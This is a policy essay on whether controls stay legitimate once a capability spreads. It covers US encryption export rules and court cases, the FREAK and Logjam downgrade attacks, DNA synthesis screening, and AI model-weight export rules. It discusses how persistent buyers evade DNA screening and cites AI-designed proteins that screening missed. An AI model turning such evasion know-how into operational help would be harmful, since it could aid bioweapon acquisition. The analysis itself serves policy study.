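After a company claims that an item is available abroad, the Secretary has four months to decide and another month to publish the result. If the item is available, the licence requirement ends unless the President overrides the finding. Under the Act, the Secretary had to publish the President's decision to override with the reasons and an estimate of the economic cost, and the President had to negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the foreign source. If the item was still available after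 six months, the government lost the power to require a licence. The President could add twelve months by certifying to Congress that the talks were progressing, so an override could last 18 months at most. For controls based on foreign policy, the Act allowed six months of negotiation, after which the Secretary had to approve licences for goods that the target countries could easily get elsewhere.

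Congress wrote these tests with physical goods in mind. A foreign factory that makes ten precision machine tools a year may leave an army short of them, so a control can stay in place because foreign supply is too small. A single program can be copied for the whole world, so a claim that encryption software is available abroad depends almost entirely on the foreign product's quality, which ordinary buyers can't judge. The people best able to judge it work for agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would rather not reveal which foreign products it can break.

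### Executive Order 13026

In November 1996, Clinton's Executive Order 13026 exempted encryption from the Act's provisions on foreign availability. His stated reasons were that encryption exports could harm national security and foreign policy even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" from abroad, and that the government could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still take foreign products into account, but no longer had to. The exemption was still in the regulations in May 2026.

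The Act already let a President keep a control despite foreign availability. The order's main effect was to remove the conditions for doing so, which were the published reasons, the negotiations and the 18-month limit. If Clinton had made an ordinary override that day and extended it as far as the Act allowed, the licence requirement would have ended in May 1998 for any product that foreign sellers still supplied. Under the order, the requirement lasted until January 2000 for most strong encryption. He could probably remove the conditions by executive order only because the Act had expired in 1994 and its provisions had since remained in force under the President's emergency powers.

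The order rested on a sound idea. A foreign substitute only helps people who look for it, and most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. American companies made most of that software. If they had built strong encryption into it, a careless smuggler would have started encrypting messages without ever deciding to, while a careful one could already buy a Swiss program. The careless smuggler is an opportunistic misuser, but here the control also delayed foreign businesses and private citizens who had done nothing wrong.

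The need for secrecy was also partly real. If the NSA could break a foreign product advertised as strong, a public finding that the product was not of comparable quality would warn its users to switch. But that reason covers only the quality of particular products, and the government was willing to discuss the rest publicly. In its 1999 report, the Bureau of Export Administration counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 American ones. It also cited a 1995 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA as evidence that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate. Officials could therefore tell the public that foreign products were inferior, while exporters who disagreed could not make them prove it in court.

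A worse defect in the reasoning is that no amount of diffusion could refute it. It would have justified the control whether there were ten foreign products or ten thousand. A control can be worth keeping even if it prevents only a small share of a very large harm, but here only the government knew the size of the harm and the share prevented, and it had excused itself from showing either.

### What foreigners could already buy

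The best public evidence on foreign encryption was a June 1999 survey from George Washington University, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). The survey found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 of the products used methods with much longer keys than the 56-bit government standard. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average.

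Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research. The count was hardly in dispute, however, because the government's figure of 656 came from an earlier edition of the same survey. How well the products worked and how many people used them are less certain, because Hoffman and colleagues added to that edition mainly by searching the web, which shows only what companies advertised. Only 167 of the products, about a fifth, definitely used one of the strong methods. That was plenty for a buyer who wanted strong encryption, but a skeptical official could reply that most foreign software still didn't have it.

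Hoffman and colleagues also repeat a presidential advisory committee's 1998 account of Brokat, a German company that supplied German banks with stronger encryption than the export versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers offered. Within four years Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Foreign buyers who wanted strong encryption had found a substitute, and American industry had lost far more than encryption sales. But the story also supports the government on one point, since the browsers that everyone else used still had the weak version.

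The 1995 government study also gave mixed evidence. It found that American companies still dominated the market and that some foreign products were less secure than their makers claimed. But customers couldn't tell, so some bought a foreign product with an impressive label over an American one that looked weaker. The study also suggested that export controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. Officials presented the study as evidence against foreign availability, yet it showed that the controls could cost American companies sales even when the foreign product was worse.

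### Code in court

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for his academic paper, its source code and his instructions in English. It withdrew its objection to the paper only after he sued.

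On 6 May 1999, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that source code can express ideas and that the licensing scheme for encryption exports was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that hardly limited them. Once they referred an application to the President, there was no deadline for an answer, and no court could review the final decision.

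These objections did not depend on diffusion and would have applied even if Snuffle had been the only encryption program in the world. On 30 September, in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion. The White House had announced a much looser policy two weeks before, and the larger panel never decided the question.

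Diffusion matters more in the case of Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 officials told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. They let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but told him that he might need a licence for the same chapter as a file. The 1996 rule exempted books but controlled disks. Officials said they were restricting what the software could do, not the ideas in it. But anyone with a scanner could turn printed code into a file. In 1997 volunteers in Europe did this with the source code of PGP, a popular program for encrypting e-mail. Years earlier, prosecutors had investigated PGP's author, Philip Zimmermann, because the program had appeared on the internet.

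In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It accepted that national security could outweigh that protection, but only if the government showed that the harms were real and that its rule "will in fact alleviate these harms in a direct and material way". Showing that encryption is dangerous doesn't meet that test. If terrorists can download an equivalent program from a Finnish server, the government has to explain what harm it prevents by requiring an Ohio professor to get a licence.

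The government never had to give that explanation. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back because the rules had changed. A third case, brought by the engineer Philip Karn, had also gone back to a lower court without an answer, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Lawyers now cite these rulings in disputes over whether the weights of an AI model are speech, but no final judgment struck down the encryption controls. The withdrawn opinion, a market full of foreign products and several bills in Congress all put pressure on the government at about the same time, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

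### What the government gave up and what it kept

In January 2000 the government stopped trying to limit key length. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad after a technical review. People who published source code for anyone to use only had to e-mail the bureau a copy or a web address. Posting code online no longer counted as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country, even though people there could download it.

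In December 2000, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, dropped their agreed key-length limit for mass-market encryption products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) made the same change in US rules.

| Rules from | What companies could export without an individual licence | What usually still needed one |
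|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 40-bit mass-market software after a review; 56-bit products with a key-recovery plan; approved key-recovery products of any strength | Other strong encryption, and source code in electronic form |
| January 2000 | Any strength to private customers after a review; public source code after a notice | Sales to governments, except of retail products |
| June 2002 | Mass-market products of any strength after a 30-day review, with no later reports | Non-retail sales to governments outside the European Union and eight other countries |

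Companies still had to submit most strong products for review before selling them, report some of their sales afterwards, and get a licence for many sales to foreign governments. The existing bans on exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria also stayed in place.

Officials had to defend these controls to Congress every year, and their arguments changed. In 1999 they disputed that foreign products were widely available and stressed that American ones were better. By the time of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *2003 Foreign Policy Report* (2003), they acknowledged that encryption was spreading overseas, but argued that it was spreading mostly among friendly countries and that a core group of large companies supplied much of the world's commercial encryption. Two years earlier the department had written that for this reason controls "can be very effective", but the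 2003 version dropped the word "very".

This argument depends on controlling suppliers. The mathematics was public and the large companies used standard methods, but a bank or ministry that wanted a supported product still had to buy it from one of them. Commerce officials noted that commercial sales leave a trail investigators can follow, and admitted that free distribution of open-source encryption was harder to restrict. Their office's figures reflect the narrowing of controls to suppliers. In the 1998 fiscal year it approved 1,575 licences for exports worth about $2 billion. In 2002 it approved 391 licences for exports worth $28.2 million, while reviewing 1,538 products and receiving 242 notices about public source code.

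The review has the best claim to have stayed legitimate after encryption spread. The NSA took part in it and learned how a product worked before foreigners started using it, which is valuable however many copies exist. Reporting served a similar purpose. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) defends it as a check on compliance that had let the government require fewer licences. The licences for government buyers also had some purpose, because the products were often large systems that needed the seller's continuing support, which buyers couldn't download. The bans on seven countries could do little to keep ordinary encryption out once code was on public websites, but they were justified by the wider policy of not trading with those governments, which doesn't depend on encryption being scarce.

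In FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*, an export lawyer, D. Morehous, objected that even widely available encryption remained under control after January 2000. The rules were so complicated that most software companies would need a specialist to follow them. Officials also refused to publish a list of the products they had already cleared, so a company with a nearly identical product could learn little from earlier decisions. Morehous's clients paid for export advice, but his complaint about the missing list is a good one, because the office had little reason to withhold from other companies that it had already cleared a method.

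### Whether the delay was worth it

Supporters of the controls can point out that the aim was to delay the day when ordinary foreign software would encrypt everything by default, not to stop every determined buyer. GILC, a coalition of civil liberties groups that opposed the controls, called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption" in *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999). If so, the controls were still delaying the spread of encryption when other critics were calling them futile. The plainest evidence of delay is the millions of people who used a 40-bit browser.

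A control can also be meant only to delay. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, which included people from the intelligence world, concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It still advised the government to relax export controls gradually rather than abolish them. An intelligence agency that knows it will lose one source of information can use the extra years to develop others.

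The size of the benefit is unknown, though, and the history since 2000 suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle to widespread encryption for long. Most web pages still travelled unencrypted until the middle of the 2010s, more than a decade after American companies could export strong encryption. Website owners were also put off by the cost of certificates and the trouble of setting it up. The controls therefore can't fully explain why strong encryption wasn't the default while they were in force.

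The commercial costs are easier to document. In fiscal 1998 the government refused only 13 licence applications, worth about $2 million, but that figure leaves out companies that built weak products to avoid needing a licence. Foreign rivals also told customers that American products came with a back door for the American government. The key-recovery policy made this easy to believe, even about products without one. The claim was most likely to put off businesses choosing a supplier, while a hostile intelligence service would have built its own encryption anyway.

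On this evidence, the controls probably delayed the adoption of encryption by careless foreign users in the early and mid-1990s. By 1999, foreign customers could choose among at least 167 strong encryption products, and most of the burden had shifted to American sellers and people who relied on their software. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether the intelligence gained was worth it.

### FREAK and Logjam

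The export controls also caused harm that nobody accounted for at the time. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which encryption method to use. Engineers in the 1990s had to make American software work with export-grade products, so they added weak methods to the list of options. After 2000 the law no longer required anyone to use these methods, but many programs and servers kept accepting them, mostly because nobody had removed them.

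In 2015 researchers published two ways to exploit this. In both, an attacker intercepts the connection, for instance by controlling a wireless network, and tampers with the opening negotiation so that the website falls back on a 512-bit export-grade key. (A 512-bit key of this type is roughly as strong as an ordinary 56-bit key.) In the first attack, FREAK, a bug made some browsers accept a weak key they had not requested. Researchers could break such a key with about $100 of rented computing. The NSA's public website was among those that still offered export-grade keys.

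Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described the second attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Many servers used the same large prime number when agreeing on a secret with a browser. An attacker could do the hardest part of the calculation once for that number, then break each new connection quickly. Adrian and colleagues did the calculation for the most common 512-bit number, which let them downgrade connections to 80% of the servers that still accepted the export option. Adrian's team and Virus Bulletin's *Weak keys and prime reuse make Diffie-Hellman implementations vulnerable* (2015) trace the weak option to the American export rules of the 1990s.

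The export rules were only partly to blame. Programmers wrote the bug behind FREAK, administrators could have switched the old options off years earlier, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either attack on a large scale. But without the rules, there would have been no export-grade option for attackers to exploit. That option endangered Americans as well as foreigners, and it lasted at least fifteen years after the government had given up the policy. A control that only withholds a product doesn't leave a weakness in other people's computers when it ends. The yearly reports to Congress counted licences, sales and fines, but not weaknesses that companies had built into their products to comply with the law.

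## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone who downloaded a strong encryption program in 1999 could run it the same evening. Scientists have put the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses into public databases, but to cause disease with one, someone must first make the sequence into a physical molecule of DNA or its chemical relative RNA (both are nucleic acids), and then turn that molecule into something that can infect a cell. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that a team did this with poliovirus in 2002.

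Most people who want a long piece of DNA still order it from a company, which makes the molecule from the sequence they send and posts it to them. The research organization RAND describes such purchases as routine. The knowledge is about as widespread as it can be, but the material still passes through suppliers who can ask who is buying it and why. In 2006 an American biosecurity advisory board recommended concentrating on this step, where a digital sequence becomes a physical one, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The same year, a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier, showing how poorly suppliers were guarding this step.

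It would be pointless to take the sequences off the internet now, but that is not a reason against requiring suppliers to screen orders.

### What a supplier checks

When a supplier receives an order for synthetic DNA, software compares the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer exists and could plausibly need the material, for instance by confirming that the person works at the university named on the order.

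An order can be legitimate despite a match. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus, and a harmless bacterium can share genes with a harmful relative. An employee therefore reviews the match, asks what the work is for, and may ask to see a licence or speak to the institution's biosafety officer. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company refuses the order and should tell the authorities. It also keeps a record, so investigators can later find out who bought what.

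When an order is flagged, a DNA supplier can ask the customer about it, and most honest customers can answer with an email. This makes screening easier on honest people than the gun-part filters that New York and California want in 3D printers. Those filters can only block a print, so every false alarm stops someone from making a harmless part such as a bracket.

No law required screening when it began. Private developers wrote the software in the mid-2000s, and the larger companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which agreed on a common procedure. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010 as voluntary good practice. But companies kept compiling their own lists of sequences of concern, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could therefore take the same order from company to company, hoping one would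 not flag it.

### Why the last few suppliers matter most

Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds much of the effort to introduce screening. Whether 80% is high depends on how hard a buyer looks for a supplier that doesn't screen.

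Let *s* be the share of suppliers that screen, and assume for now that screening always stops a dangerous order. A buyer who picks one supplier at random gets the order through with probability 1 − *s*. If the buyer tries *n* suppliers, the probability that at least one doesn't screen is 1 − *s*^*n*.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance with one supplier | Chance with five suppliers |
|---|---|---|
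| 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% |

If 80% of suppliers screen orders, a careless buyer who places one order has a one in five chance of reaching a supplier that doesn't. Someone who tries five suppliers has about a two in three chance of finding one. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from zero to 80% therefore lowers the careless buyer's chance by 80 percentage points, but the persistent buyer's by only 33. The other 67 points would disappear only if the remaining fifth of suppliers also screened.

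The main argument for requiring every supplier to screen is that a voluntary scheme recruits only the companies willing to join, and a persistent buyer needs only one that isn't. Companies that stay out can also charge less and deliver faster, since they have no compliance staff to pay. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) calls this a free-rider problem, because careful companies bear the cost of protection that careless competitors undermine. The paper cites a count in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide had screening that an outsider could identify. The count gives a tiny firm the same weight as a giant, and some of the other suppliers may screen without advertising it, so the share of orders screened is surely much higher than 10%, though still far from universal.

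The table assumes that buyers choose at random. A buyer who knew which suppliers don't screen would need only one attempt, whatever the coverage. Monrad and colleagues therefore want rules and public statements to leave a bad actor unsure which companies might let an order through. This is in some tension with Fuller's requirement that rules be public, though customers can know that they must identify themselves and explain an unusual order without seeing the details of the software. Customers also need someone to complain to if a company wrongly refuses their order.

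The table also leaves out the effect of reporting refused orders to the police. Suppose coverage is 80% and half of all refusals lead the police to stop the buyer before he can place another order. His chance of success over five attempts then falls from 67% to 33%. If every refusal led to this, his chance would fall to 20%, the same as for a single order. Reporting can thus reduce a persistent buyer's chances as much as recruiting most of the remaining suppliers would, provided that someone reads the reports and acts on them quickly.

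### What the law requires

Outside the United States, hardly anyone is under a specific legal duty to screen.

| Place | Main instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026, with full effect from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 | Nobody until the EU adopts it, probably in 2027 |
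| China | No national rule on screening | Nobody |

The American government promoted screening by attaching conditions to its research funding. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that anyone receiving federal life-science research money would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids, and the machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework. According to purchasing guidance from Rutgers University, those suppliers had to state publicly that they complied, screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for three years. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages, one from April 2025 and a stricter one from October 2026.

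The framework grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered officials to look for ways to extend screening to privately funded research and to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a task that took them 18 months.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the new policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the screening software and the suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers must check customers and keep records for at least eight years. Screening organizations will report flagged orders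 directly to authorities such as the FBI. A university that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

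A funding condition is easy to defend because nobody has to take the money. But it binds only those who do, however dangerous other people's work may be. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and a private laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will find it simplest to screen everyone. NTI agrees that companies with both federally funded and private customers may do so, but sees little reason for a company with only private customers to pay for screening.

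Two bipartisan bills in Congress would close that gap, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into a law covering every supplier, reseller and machine maker, whoever the buyer is. Neither had passed by late 2026, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Unusually, much of the industry wants to be regulated. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter that the think tank helped to organize. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA makers have a commercial motive, since requiring every company to screen orders would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping the checks, and large companies can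 afford compliance costs that might put a small one out of business. Mehta and Hopkins count this among the risks of regulation. In *Competitive Compliance* (2026), Franz, Hovde and Weathers reply that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper.

Franz and colleagues also cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. Any such figure depends on a guess about how often someone would try to cause an epidemic, and nobody has good data on that. But the benefits could be less than a third of the estimate and still cover the costs, which are small and mostly visible.

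The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* gives wider access to synthetic DNA, together with AI and growing expertise, as a reason for introducing safeguards. This is the opposite of the argument that controls become pointless once a capability spreads. As more people learn what to do with DNA, a check at the point of sale becomes more useful. But the guidance is voluntary, as the minister Lord Vallance said in a parliamentary answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). By August, ministers were considering a legal duty to check customers and report suspicious orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

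The EU proposal is stricter than anything in force elsewhere. It would bind every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU, require reports of suspicious transactions and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. National governments would enforce it. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

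Mehta and Hopkins write that China is the largest market without national guidance. Big Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech nevertheless belong to the consortium and say they screen orders. They have a reason to continue, because buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's spending on synthetic DNA, and foreign companies must meet American standards to sell to federally funded buyers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reduce risk in about half of the world's orders. By the arithmetic above, that would be much more effective against careless buyers than persistent ones.

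Coverage also raises a question of fairness between countries. Researchers in 15 African countries told interviewers that their suppliers did little or no screening, mostly because their governments had no clear rules on DNA synthesis. Zakaria and colleagues warn that if rich countries make the most advanced methods a condition of entry, small suppliers elsewhere may give up on screening. They would rather have every supplier start with a simple check and improve it later. IBBIS, a Geneva organization, offers free software for this. It runs the project from Switzerland so that no single country appears to control it, which may matter to suppliers in Lagos or Hanoi that don't want to enforce a list drawn up in Washington.

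### What tests of screening found

The arithmetic so far has assumed that companies that screen will catch dangerous orders. Zakaria and colleagues report a test, led by researchers at MIT, in which a fictitious organization with no laboratory placed orders that suppliers should have stopped. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the orders, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the consortium. On that evidence, effective coverage was about 5%, whatever share of the companies said they screened.

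The people who placed those orders understood the screening systems well, so the result shows what a skilled and determined buyer can do. It is much weaker evidence about an opportunistic misuser, whose order a basic check is more likely to catch. It is very strong evidence against relying on suppliers' own statements that they comply, as the 2024 framework did for most of them. If NIST tests suppliers regularly and without warning, the new policy will fix the framework's worst fault.

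A 2025 paper in *Science* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues showed that AI design tools could produce versions of harmful proteins that screening programs often missed. Major suppliers then updated their programs, but in later tests the updated programs still varied in quality. The people who run screening therefore have to keep improving it.

Monrad and colleagues say that recent technical advances, including AI agents, mean many current screening procedures may be inadequate without further repairs. They are funding those repairs and are optimistic about them. But even though their organization has committed so much to screening, they accept that it could turn out to be less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would fund other work instead.

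Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes a different criticism. She told *Science* that ordering DNA is only one of several ways to get dangerous biological material, and she wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic. Screening therefore can't block every route, but that isn't a reason to abandon it, since it is cheap and doesn't compete for the same staff or equipment.

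### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Researchers like these machines because they don't have to wait for a delivery, but the owner can also enter a sequence without any company seeing the order. If the machines became cheap, capable and common, suppliers could no longer control synthesis by screening orders. DNA synthesis would then be much like banknote printing, where anyone who might misuse the equipment already has it.

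Regulators have responded by turning to the makers of the machines, who are far fewer than the users. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that American guidance from 2023 recommended that synthesizers work only for authorized staff, screen sequences and log what they print, and that makers protect them against tampering. The 2024 framework required makers to check who was buying. Under the stricter 2026 policy, machines bought by federally funded laboratories must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. NIST will set conditions for limited offline use. The EU proposal would also require built-in screening, and a bill introduced in California in February 2026 covers both makers of synthesis equipment and suppliers of DNA.

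The new American rule restores a supplier's check on DNA that laboratories make themselves, because the synthesizer must be authorized before each job. The privacy objection to 3D-printer filters also applies here, since a laboratory must send its designs to someone else, but it is weaker because most laboratories already do that when they order DNA.

The rule covers only new machines, and Gronvall points out that laboratories already have many synthesizers. The policy encourages makers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for these but doesn't require them to. The number of old machines therefore matters, and so does the date a binding rule begins, because any unscreened machine sold before then may stay in use for years. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on making these machines secure.

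This control is more vulnerable than any other control on DNA to the argument that regulation loses its legitimacy once anyone can reproduce what it regulates. It will work while only a few companies make DNA synthesizers, but it would fail if anyone could build one from common parts. Regulators should decide on it before that happens and review the decision if it does.

### Whether a novice could use the DNA

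Someone who gets the material still has to handle it competently in a laboratory, and much of that skill comes from practice. AI models might change this by coaching beginners through the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest controlled experiment on the question so far.

The organizers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. The organizers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The main measure was how many participants completed three core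 tasks, which used a harmless virus to model part of the work of producing one. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do a delicate job helped beginners more than reading about it.

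The trial supports the view that practical skill was still a serious barrier in 2025. More than nine in ten participants failed, even though they had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and no one trying to stop them. The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that the trial had almost a two-in-three chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success, and about a one-in-four chance of missing a tripling.

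It also doesn't show what the models of late 2026 would do. The participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which several generations of stronger models have since replaced. Many of the participants' errors in 2025 came from the models, which often recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. People have also become better at using AI, and some laboratories now let software run the equipment, which would reduce the need for manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A government that based policy on it today would be using a measurement more than a year out of date.

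The organizers also supplied the laboratory, the materials and the DNA, so the trial tested only the skill barrier. Outside the trial, an attacker would also have to obtain those supplies. If newer models do teach beginners the laboratory work, getting the DNA will be the hardest remaining step for more people, and screening orders will stop more of them than it does now.

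## Rules that lapse when a capability is available elsewhere

Regulators can wait until a capability has spread and then reconsider the control, or they can write into the rule what happens when the capability spreads. The foreign-availability test in American export law is an early example of the second approach. Several AI rules now have similar provisions, but they differ widely in what they count as available. In June 2026, availability elsewhere became central to a dispute over a government order that took two of the world's most capable AI models offline for more than two weeks.

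### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created the first export category for model weights. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies based in the United States or 18 listed partners could mostly receive the weights without a licence, and officials would normally refuse licences for anyone else. According to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS didn't think the rule covered any existing model.

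BIS required no licence for three groups of models: those with published weights, however capable; closed models built on a published one with little extra training; and closed models weaker than the best published one. The archived text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) defines the third group as models trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks," as the most advanced published model.

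BIS argued that nobody who wanted a model to threaten American security would bother to obtain a closed one that was weaker than a model they could download for free. It gave a different reason for exempting published weights, which was that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time.

Only the reason about weaker closed models depends on the capability having already spread, and it holds as long as the published model is as good for the attacker's purpose. The exemption for published weights went further, because it covered the act of publishing even when nobody outside the company yet had the capability. An American developer would have needed a licence, with a presumption of refusal, to send its most advanced weights to one bank in Brazil, but could have posted the same weights online for the whole world, including China, without one. The encryption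 rules of the 1990s similarly let Peter Junger export code in a book but not on a disk.

The test for weaker models also had a technical flaw. BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for a model's capability, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. ArentFox Schiff's legal commentary *The Parting Blow* notes that the limit could rise as developers published better models. If it took 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model as good as the best published one, closed models trained with fewer would have needed no licence.

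But developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing, which would have made the exemption less effective. Suppose someone published a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that matched the best closed one. Read literally, the exemption would have covered only closed models trained with fewer operations than that, which were below the 10^26 threshold anyway. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a licence, even though anyone could download an equally capable one.

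An average of general benchmarks also poorly predicts any one dangerous skill, as Kimi K3's failure on the browser attacks showed. Under a clause like this, publishing a model like Kimi K3 could exempt from the rules a closed model that has similar general scores but is much better at hacking.

A company could decide for itself whether its model was weak enough to be exempt, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If it was unsure, it could ask BIS to classify the model. The result would have depended heavily on which benchmarks went into the average, and the company had an interest in its model being exempt.

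Nobody found out how well this would work, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS complained that the rule burdened American companies and offended countries ranked below the closest allies. These complaints were mostly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that BIS had not specifically addressed what would happen to the controls on model weights.

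### California's carve-out for public information

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, has a much narrower clause. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

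AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to another company's chatbot. If Z.ai publishes a model that explains something dangerous, an American company whose model explains the same thing still has to count the risk. As a result, a series of careless model releases can't weaken the standard.

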